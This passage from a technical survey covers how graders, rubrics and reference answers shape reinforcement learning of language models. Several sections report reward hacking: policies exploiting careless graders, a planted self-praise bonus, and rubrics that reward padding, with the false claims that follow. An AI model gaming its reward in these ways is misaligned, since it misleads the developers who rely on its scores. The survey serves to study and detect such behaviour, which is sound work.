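Converting these errors to the false positive and false negative rates used elsewhere depends on the share of criteria the responses really met. If that share was about 30%, close to the untrained policy's score, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 15% of unmet medical criteria and rejected about 23% of met ones. Its index would then be about 0.6, and random mistakes at that level would only slow learning.

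For each subject, the researchers trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend.

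Some of the rise could come from how it is measured. Once a policy stops improving, it earns fewer deserved new credits, so random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off.

The policy still improved with the weaker grader. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200. Further training lowered it to 27.7% by step 450, erasing about a fifth of the gain. With the stronger grader, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

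The same thing happened with larger policies. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions, the share of new credits that were wrong began near 39% for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and rose by about 25 percentage points for each. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, so they learned more, but they still exploited the grader.

GPT-4o-mini is weaker than the other graders but not clearly weaker than any of the policies, even the largest. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test how well it would answer the questions itself. The experiment therefore shows what a careless grader does, and a grader clearly weaker than its policy could do worse.

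### Three ways of giving undeserved credit

Altogether the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 described the structural reason for each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted some of them, as with the ankle that the reply said to rest but not to raise.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something the response only implied. A reply that says "ibuprofen isn't a good idea for you" might earn credit for explaining the risk of bleeding.
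- In 29.4%, the response was on the right subject but didn't make the required claim. A general remark about side effects might pass for a list of the signs of bleeding.

The proportions of each kind of mistake hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes. The mistakes came mostly from careless reading rather than missing medical knowledge, so rubric writers can help weak graders avoid some of them by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what the response must say.

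A capable grader can also have a bias that the policy learns to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B as grader, and added a bonus for a harmless-looking feature, such as particular words or praise for the response itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It learned sooner when good responses already tended to contain the feature. On instruction-following tasks, it took 116 steps to exploit favoured words and 478 to exploit self-praise, which at first appeared more often in poor responses. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

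The bonus was artificial, so the experiment can't show how often strong graders have such preferences. Gupta and Joshi report a less artificial case. Graders that reasoned before giving a verdict resisted direct exploitation, but the policy's responses eventually also fooled the stronger model whose verdicts were treated as correct.

### Knowing when to stop

Using a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, and a developer whose policy is already among the best may not have a stronger panel. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other model, the self-internalization gap. They give the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each prompt. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds each response when it sees only the prompt, and how probable when it also sees the rubric:

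$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\,\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is a response and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more probable with the rubric than without it. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training grader's reward did not show this peak, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Using the gap to decide when to stop training brought a modest benefit. In the tests with three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13 points of the best panel score on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the grader's highest reward lost 0.45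 to 1.81 points.

Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record can't reveal accepted errors still holds, because the gap uses the policy's own reading of the rubric, which is outside that record. The gap can't identify which credits were wrong or detect a fault in the rubric.

### When the verdicts are right and the rubric is incomplete

To look for faults in the rubrics, the researchers used the policy trained with the better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical questions. The panel of three models compared its responses with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

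The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to write longer responses, with the average growing from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to presence criteria, which reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to absence criteria, which reward avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

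A rubric's author can list the facts a good reply should contain, but not every way a reply could mislead. An extra paragraph may earn a point for mentioning something, and a mistake in it usually loses no points. The researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation between the weights and the decline.

The comparison without rubrics is not neutral either, because its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of response that the rubrics encouraged. Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader.

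HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should include and 22.5% on what it should leave out. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating, judged without rubrics, fell by only 0.24 points. But the policy's HealthBench score had been rising for most of its training, so a test that uses rubrics may miss a decline that training on rubrics has caused. This is another reason to trust the 7% gain that Gunjal and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions more than the 31% gain on HealthBench.

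Rubrics written before training also can't anticipate faults that the policy develops later, which is why some developers revise them as training proceeds.

### Giving the rubric to a copy of the policy

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, remove the grader. Like the teams behind *Rubrics as Rewards* and the study of reward hacking, they work at Scale AI. Their method relies on a model doing much better when it can read the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B met 33% of the medical criteria by weight when it saw only the question, and 78% when it also saw the rubric. Some of that gain comes from copying, since many criteria state the fact the reply should contain.

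The researchers make two copies of the policy. The student continues to learn and sees only the question, while the teacher stays fixed and sees the question and the rubric. At each step the student writes one response. For every token in it, the teacher calculates which token it would have written next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q,\, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid q,\, R,\, y_{<t})\big)$$

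Here $q$ is the question, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the response so far, $T$ the length of the full response in tokens, and $D$ a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student has written "For the pain, you could take". Its next word might be "aspirin", but the teacher gives that word a low probability because the rubric it was given lists aspirin as a fault. The student therefore gets a correction at the word where the response goes wrong, whereas GRPO spreads one reward over the entire response.

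Rezaei and colleagues tested this on four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with GRPO, which used GPT-4o-mini as its grader. GPT-5.4 scored the trained models. The new method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science, against 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. The two did about equally well, given that most results come from a single run. But GRPO needed around a million grading requests for medicine and 1.6 million for science, while the new method needed none.

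The student's responses also contained fewer false claims than those of the model trained with GRPO. A language model extracted and checked the medical claims made by Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench questions. The untrained model made 15.8 claims per response, of which 30.5% (about 5) were false. After GRPO it made 38.4, of which 45.1% (about 17) were false, and after the new method 25.8, of which 35.1% (about 9) were false. Removing the grader thus reduced the number of false claims, but the rubrics still encouraged the policy to make claims beyond its knowledge.

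No grader is involved, so the problem of a grader weaker than the policy doesn't arise. The teacher limits what the student can learn, because it can only demonstrate what the policy could already do when given the rubric. In practice the student gained on average only about 20% of the teacher's advantage on medical questions and 11% on science.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini, GRPO matched the new method on medical questions (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it on science questions (39.2 against 35.9).

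## Who writes the answers when the policy is ahead of its authors

A weak grader can mark the falling-ball question because somebody has already worked out that the answer is 19.8 m/s. One objection to the whole method is that writing a correct answer takes ability too, so privileged information only moves the need for ability from the grader to the author. Once a policy solves problems that nobody else can solve, nobody will be able to write the reference answers, tests or rubrics for them.

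The objection would be decisive if authors, like graders without a reference, had to solve whatever problem came up on the spot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million responses during training, and its grader had to mark every one. An author can spend a day on a single answer, drop a problem that turns out to be too hard, take the answer from a document, start with the answer and invent a question to fit it, or wait for events to supply it. Only some of these advantages remain once the policy overtakes the author.

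### Experts with more time

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors changed some parameters of a calculation they had already published. One problem concerns a model of a black hole in four spacetime dimensions. One of the physicists who published the five-dimensional version needed about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before today's AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved it, and they would have needed several days.

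The author's head start gave an advantage of several days over an equally able rival, but little advantage over the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and other tools, got 98% of the 50 answers right for an average of under $3 per problem. The same answers could still be used to train the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which got 54%. Training GPT-6 Astra on them would barely improve it, because nearly all its responses would earn the same reward. Experts can therefore write answers for a policy that outperforms them when they have an hour per problem, as long as it doesn't still outperform them when they have a week.

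Expert time is expensive, so developers try to reuse experts' judgments. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into one rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question, and checked it against the experts' grades before training. A language model then applied the rubric to every new rewrite.

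The full reward also depended on whether the search found a passage containing a known answer. The full reward gave different scores within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for an all-or-nothing reward, so the policy had more to learn from. Searches returned the right passages among their first three results up to 6% more often.

The four criteria describe any good query and contain no answers. A reusable rubric like this would not help much with a physics problem, where the grader needs facts about that problem.

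### Stronger models as authors

A stronger model can write the answers for a weaker policy, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the marking schemes for Qwen3-4B. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), stronger models supplied good responses, and GPT-4.1 used them to work out what a rubric should contain. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the grader was GPT-4.1-mini, probably the more capable of the two.

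Zhang and colleagues first asked which of a grader's mistakes matter most. If training penalises the policy for moving away from its original version, its final probabilities are

$$\pi_r(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2. The best tenth of the original responses then makes up 40% of what the trained policy writes. Mistakes in ranking the best responses therefore do the most harm, and those are the responses that a weak author finds hardest to tell apart.

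GPT-4.1 started with a rubric based on the question alone. It then compared the two responses that scored highest under that rubric and added criteria to separate them. Two strong responses about a patient with serious symptoms had tied, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the reply should call for urgent imaging, which only one of them did.

The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's response to one from Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that reasons before answering. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 agreed on which of two good responses was better.

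| Responses behind the rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance | Agreement on good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four strong pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

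Better examples led to better rubrics, which led to a better policy. The rubrics still agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of good responses. Ties counted as disagreements, so this is not necessarily worse than guessing, but it leaves a lot of room for error where errors matter most. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the win rates it judged are a lenient test of the policy.

A developer whose policy is already the best model available can still have a slower version of it write the reference answers, by thinking for longer or making many attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. GPT-OSS-120B produced the majority answers for Meta's experiment in this way, but it was stronger than the policy being trained. In principle, a policy can learn to do in one attempt what used to take it eight. But it can't learn to solve problems that the slower version gets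 wrong, and the two probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Documents as answer keys

An author who can't solve a problem may be able to find the solution in print. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government archive. GPT-OSS-120B read each document and wrote questions that made sense without it, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the question, while the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the rubric and the original passage.

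The rubrics only had to be written once, while grading took 2,048 requests at every training step, so it made sense to use the larger model to write the rubrics and the smaller one to grade. The policy's score on unseen questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The same grader scored answers in both training and testing, so part of this rise may reflect the grader's biases.

The scores on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, are better evidence. They rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on the hardest part. The questions have four options, so the policy started at about the level of guessing and ended with about a third right. All of this comes from one run, and both the author and the grader were more capable than the policy.

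The author in this method only has to read, because the problem-solving ability comes from the scientists who did the research. The method could therefore work for a policy that solves problems better than the author, provided the document contains something the policy doesn't know. That condition is getting harder to meet. GPT-6 Astra still solved 92% of the physics problems without web access, and most of the other agents that Chandra and colleagues tested also did only slightly worse without it, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature. *PHYRD* (2026) therefore builds its physics problems, reference solutions and scoring criteria from newly published research and adds more as new papers appear.

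The research in a document can also be wrong, and a policy that notices a mistake will lose marks for not repeating it.

### Problems built from a known answer

Some problems are easy to make and hard to solve. For example, an author can write an integration problem without integrating anything. The author starts with a function such as x² sin x, uses a fixed rule to work out its derivative, 2x sin x + x² cos x, and asks the policy for a function with that derivative. There is no such simple rule for finding one, and it can be very hard.

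The grader doesn't need the original function either. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks integrals by evaluating them numerically at several points. This is better than comparing the response with the author's function, which could reject a correct answer such as x² sin x + 5.

A similar method works for programs. A script takes a working program that has tests, reverses a comparison or deletes a line, and keeps the change if at least one test now fails. The policy has to repair the program, and the original tests check the repair. This works even though the script can't fix programs, and nobody has to write new tests, which models often get wrong. The tests can still miss errors, as tests usually do. Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones, which come from misunderstanding what the program was for.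 A policy could therefore become very good at finding reversed comparisons without getting much better at handling other faults.

An author can also start from an obscure fact and write a question from clues that lead to it, but the clues may fit other answers too. An author with Budapest in mind might ask for the capital city on the Danube that begins with B, and Belgrade and Bratislava would be equally correct. Starting from the answer ensures that it fits the question, but not that it is the only one that fits. Ruling out the others takes knowledge of the subject, and a strong policy may find an alternative that the author missed.

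The objection fails when a program can check whether an answer meets the problem's conditions, as it can for integrals. The problem's author can then be far weaker than the policy, and the problems can get harder as the policy improves. As He and colleagues put it, "A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves". They list number puzzles, programs and formal proofs alongside integration. In a preliminary experiment with this kind of reward, the policy kept improving.

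These are nearly all mathematical or programming tasks. A doctor could start from a disease and invent a patient who has it, but would need to know how the disease presents. If the policy's information about this were better than the doctor's, it could reasonably give a different diagnosis and be marked wrong.

### Answers that arrive later

The person who writes a forecasting question doesn't need to know the answer. If the question is whether a river will flood next year, the grader only has to look up what happened. This works however good the policy becomes, because whether the river floods doesn't depend on anyone's ability to predict it. Likewise, a chemist can ask whether a new compound will dissolve in water and then test it.

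The policy should give a probability, and the reward should make honesty pay. Let $f$ be the forecast and $o$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common choice of reward is $1 - (f - o)^2$. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - (f - p)^2 - p(1 - p)$$

which is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

A single outcome can still reward the worse forecast. If the true chance of a flood is 70%, no flood occurs in 30% of cases, and a forecast of 30% then earns 0.91 while the correct forecast earns 0.51. Every response in the group is scored against the same outcome, so the effect resembles the random flips of whole groups that training tolerated in the experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye. The developer needs many questions to outweigh such outcomes.

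The other drawback is that developers have to wait for the answers. They can avoid this by asking about events that happened after the policy's training text ends, but there are only so many of these, and a policy with web access could look them up. For questions about the next decade, developers would still have to wait.

### How often the authors are now wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that experts in many subjects wrote to test AI models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check 98 of the exam's physics questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had got all of them wrong on every attempt, according to the answer key. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

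The collection has 202 such questions, so at least 43% were faulty. The true share may be higher, because the physicists didn't check the questions where the model's answer had been marked correct. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. With the faulty questions removed, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although it still solved roughly the same number of questions. The physicists also reviewed a separate set of 50 expert-written problems about the physics of solids and similar materials, repairing 29 and discarding 1.

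This does not prove that the model is a better physicist than the authors. Question writers make mistakes that other physicists could find once they knew where to look. Chandra and colleagues give more direct evidence. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers first looked wrong because they differed from the contributors' answers, but they were right and the model had found errors in the human solutions. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the answer key had to allow for more than one choice.

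An answer key with a constant error rate becomes a bigger problem as the policy improves. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the policy's mistakes are independent of the key's, and no response matches a wrong reference.

| Policy's accuracy | Responses the grader rejects | Share of rejected responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 49% |
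| 99% | 6.0% | 83% |

When the policy is as accurate as the key, about half of the rejections come from errors in the key, and when the policy is more accurate, most of them do. A disagreement is then a good reason to check the reference answer, and experts can do this for a small number of disputed questions even if they could not have written all the answers correctly.

### What wrong references do in training

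A wrong answer in the key only wastes the question if the policy never writes that answer, but it does harm if the policy makes the same mistake as the author. Suppose the policy writes the key's wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time. The grader then accepts 30 of every 80 wrong responses and no correct ones, so Youden's index for that question is −0.375. Each time the question comes up, training makes the policy worse at it.

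Zhu and Kang ran an extreme test of this by using a model's own mistakes as references. Previous researchers had trained on supposedly wrong answers and lost less than 5 points on MATH-500, which suggested that correct answers hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those answers were right, because either the answer key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

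They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, with math-verify as the grader. The policy did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The drop in performance grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

During training, the policy's average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to write. A developer who judged training by its reward would have preferred the corrupted data. Given several tries at each problem, the policy also solved fewer of them than the untrained model did.

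Zhu and Kang then studied human mistakes in BIRD, a widely used dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Two of the researchers checked each of 600 examples, one proposing a correction and the other verifying it, and they had to correct 372 of them (62%). Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for random grading errors did not reliably help. The mistakes came from carelessness or ambiguous questions, not from the annotators being less capable than the policy. Careful people could correct them, but every example took two people's time.

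### Letting the policy vote

If nobody can supply an answer, a developer can use the policy's most common answer. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy answers a question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and a rule rewards the responses that match it. The grader uses no information that the policy lacks.

Zuo and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME competition problems. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the policy answers a question 16 times, and two responses are correct, three give the same wrong answer, and the other eleven each give a different wrong answer. The label is the most common answer, so it is wrong, but the grader still rightly rejects those eleven responses. The policy's mistakes on the AIME were similarly scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6%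 of its responses.

The policy solved about 13% of the problems, so a grader that rejected everything would have been right about 87% of the time, only about five points below the 92%. In the example, the grader accepts three of the fourteen wrong responses and neither of the correct ones, which gives an index of −0.21. Every wrong label therefore pushes the policy away from the right answer.

The method can still work, because the policy learns a lot from the correct labels, and the wrong ones are mostly for problems it rarely solved to begin with. The policy's AIME score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, though it trained on the test questions, without their answers, and may have seen some of them before. On the hardest part of GPQA, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. With a smaller model, Zuo and colleagues found a gain of 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 17 on the hardest.

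Long runs collapse, and He and colleagues explain why. If the most common answer makes up a share $p$ of the policy's responses, training pulls this share towards a new value $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and β is again the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2. An answer that starts with 3 of 16 responses has odds of 3 to 13. The odds double each time, and after five rounds the answer makes up 88% of the responses. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but the direction is the same, and the answer that was ahead at the start wins whether it is right or wrong.

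He et al. tested majority voting with Qwen3-1.7B on a set of mathematics problems. At first, it worked as well as training on the correct answers, or slightly better. Then the policy's accuracy on other problems fell while its reward kept rising, which happened after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Small sets of questions were safer. In a separate test that rewarded the policy's confidence instead of agreement, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, and the policy's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

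Overall scores can hide the damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, yet their average accuracy stayed level or rose. A policy can make up for the problems it loses by becoming more consistent on problems it often solves.

Taking more samples does not solve this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the error of a vote into chance error from sampling and bias in the policy itself. If the policy gives the right answer 25% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, a vote among 16 responses will sometimes pick the right one, but a vote among 10,000 almost never will. They conclude that, in general, nobody can detect this bias without outside information.

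Adding a little outside information to the vote helps a lot. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check responses before the votes are counted, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. Gupta and Joshi report that the tool's approvals were right only 25 to 39% of the time, yet giving approved responses more weight beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding the unapproved responses hurt results.

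In another study, a policy trained only on majority answers that had passed a check in Lean scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 for one trained on the correct answers. A third study used correct answers for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately but not when they chose them at random. If experts can write only a few answers, which problems they answer may matter more than how many.

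## When answers, tests and rubrics go out of date

A reference answer that was correct when written can be wrong by the time a policy trains on it. Facts change, and so does the software that tests run on. Rubrics can also go out of date because the policy itself changes. Once every response meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good responses from bad ones. The policy may also develop faults during training that the rubric's author never saw and so couldn't list.

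### Changing facts and software

NATO had 30 members in 2022, 31 from April 2023 and 32 from March 2024. If the reference answer is still 30, a grader that follows it gives full reward to a policy whose training text ends in 2022 and answers 30, but rejects the correct answer from a policy with newer text or web access. An old answer key therefore does the most harm to the newest policies. A grader that overrules the reference can help only if it has up-to-date information.

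A simple remedy is to put the date in the question. If an organization had 30 members in June 2022, the answer for that date will always be 30. But when the answer has to be current, as with the recommended treatment for a disease, someone has to look it up again.

Software changes can make a correct program fail. The Python library pandas, which handles tables of data, removed a method called `append` in version 2.0, so a program that uses it runs under version 1.5 but crashes under 2.0. A test that compares printed text can also start rejecting programs it used to accept, because a Python list containing the NumPy number 3.0 prints as `[3.0]` under NumPy 1 and as `[np.float64(3.0)]` under NumPy 2.

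Developers can keep verdicts from changing by storing the tests with the exact software versions they were written for, but the policy then keeps earning rewards for code that fails on current versions. Rerunning the reference solution under the new versions is a simple check that needs no language model. If the solution fails, either it or the test is out of date.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on the value of current information. The paper describes training an 8-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write reports with citations. In one comparison, a model wrote the rubrics either from memory or from documents found by a web search. After 500 training steps, the policy's average score on four tests rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with the rubrics from memory and to 56.7 with those from the search. Nearly all the gain came from one test, on reviewing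 scientific literature. Search results also add detail, so the 1.1-point difference doesn't measure the value of up-to-date facts alone.

### When every response meets a criterion

The chest-pain rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 for saying that the father shouldn't drive himself. Suppose all four responses in a group now tell the user to call an ambulance, but only the first says the father shouldn't drive.

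| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the ambulance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Points for driving | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Advantage without the ambulance criterion | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The most important criterion has no effect on training. Raising its weight to 100 would change nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. If $g_{ij}$ is the verdict on response $i$ for criterion $j$, $w_j$ the weight and $Z$ the sum of the positive weights, then

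$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j w_j\,(g_{ij} - \bar{g}_j)$$

and the term for a criterion is zero whenever every response gets the same verdict. Such a criterion is saturated if every response meets it and unreachable if none does. Once all four responses also mention driving, every reward is 1 and the policy learns nothing, even if one response buries its advice under a page of home remedies.

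A saturated criterion is still worth keeping because it lowers the score of any later response that fails it. A response that doesn't mention the ambulance loses 10 of the 14 points and falls far below the others.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such criteria are before training. In responses sampled from two models on 1,300 prompts, 17–26% of the criteria were saturated and 20–33% were unreachable, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The weights people had given the criteria were almost unrelated to whether the criteria separated the responses.

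*RuACT* (2026) followed Qwen3-4B through 200 steps of training on medical questions. About 36% of the criteria were saturated and 25% unreachable, and the total stayed close to 60% throughout. Most of the problem in this run therefore came from rubrics that suited the policy badly from the start, rather than from ageing. Rubrics may age more noticeably when developers reuse them for a much stronger policy.

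### Moving weight to criteria that still divide the group

The method of Tyagi and colleagues, called POW3R, keeps the criteria and adjusts their weights after each pass through the training prompts:

1. For each criterion, it calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on the prompt's 16 responses. This is 0 if they all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.
2. It divides this by the average for criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or style.
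3. It moves the result halfway towards 1 and keeps it between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves the criterion's multiplier, which starts at 1, a fifth of the way to this target.
5. It multiplies the original weights by the multipliers and rescales them so that every category counts equally.

Suppose three criteria in a category have equal weights, and 16, 8 and 1 of the 16 responses meet them, respectively. Their targets are 0.67, 1.50 and 0.98. The criterion that half the responses meet gains the most, and the one they all meet keeps some weight in case the policy stops meeting it.

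Taking weight from a saturated criterion doesn't by itself change the advantages in GRPO. In the chest-pain example, halving the ambulance criterion's weight spreads the rewards further apart, but GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widened the spread by 25–37%, and this division must cancel some of that increase too. The reweighting still makes a criterion that splits the responses evenly count for more than a lopsided one. It also gives more influence to a category with many saturated criteria, because more of that category's weight rests on the criteria on which responses still differ.

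The table shows scores on a hard subset of HealthBench, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.4-nano, which is probably more capable than the policies, graded the responses during training.

| Policy | Untrained | Plain weighted sum | Categories weighted equally | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

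POW3R beat the plain sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points, but between 29% and 63% of that advantage came from weighting the categories equally. Adjusting the individual criteria added 0.8 to 2.2 points.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes DIVA, which weights criteria almost entirely by how much the verdicts vary and ignores the original weights. A trivial criterion that some responses in a group pass and others fail could then outweigh a vital one. *MetaRubric* (2026) moves weight towards criteria that the policy still fails. It pools similar criteria across prompts, because each criterion appears too rarely to measure on its own. The extra weight can't help with a criterion that every response in a group fails.

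### Splitting criteria that have become too easy

When every response meets a criterion, *RuACT* adds narrower ones to tell the responses apart. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes up to five from the question and the original criterion, without seeing the responses. For "tells the user to call an ambulance", it might write "says so in the first sentence" and "explains why waiting is dangerous". Qwen3-32B then grades the eight responses on each new criterion, and *RuACT* keeps at most three that separate them. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the new ones share the other half.

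The policy rarely does what unreachable criteria require. It met them in 1% of responses when the prompt contained only the question, and in 91% when the prompt also stated the criterion. *RuACT* therefore trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt includes the criterion, much like the self-distillation method described earlier. It does this only if a response written with the criterion in the prompt scores higher overall than every response written without it.

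With both changes, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1 on four medical and science tests, compared with 56.5 for ordinary GRPO and 57.3 for a simplified version of POW3R's reweighting. The ranking held when a second model graded the answers. However, each result comes from a single run, and both the writer and the grader were much larger than the policy.

Most of the narrower criteria were useless, and 64% of the 93,523 candidates gave all eight responses the same verdict. Even a criterion that separates the responses may not separate the good from the bad. To test this, the researchers checked how often the rewards ranked two responses in the same order as an independent model did:

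| Criteria used | Pairs of responses with different rewards | Agreement with the independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With narrower criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With narrower criteria, shuffled | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs and agreed least with the independent model. Selecting criteria only because they divide the group may therefore add noise.

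### Finding faults that no criterion names

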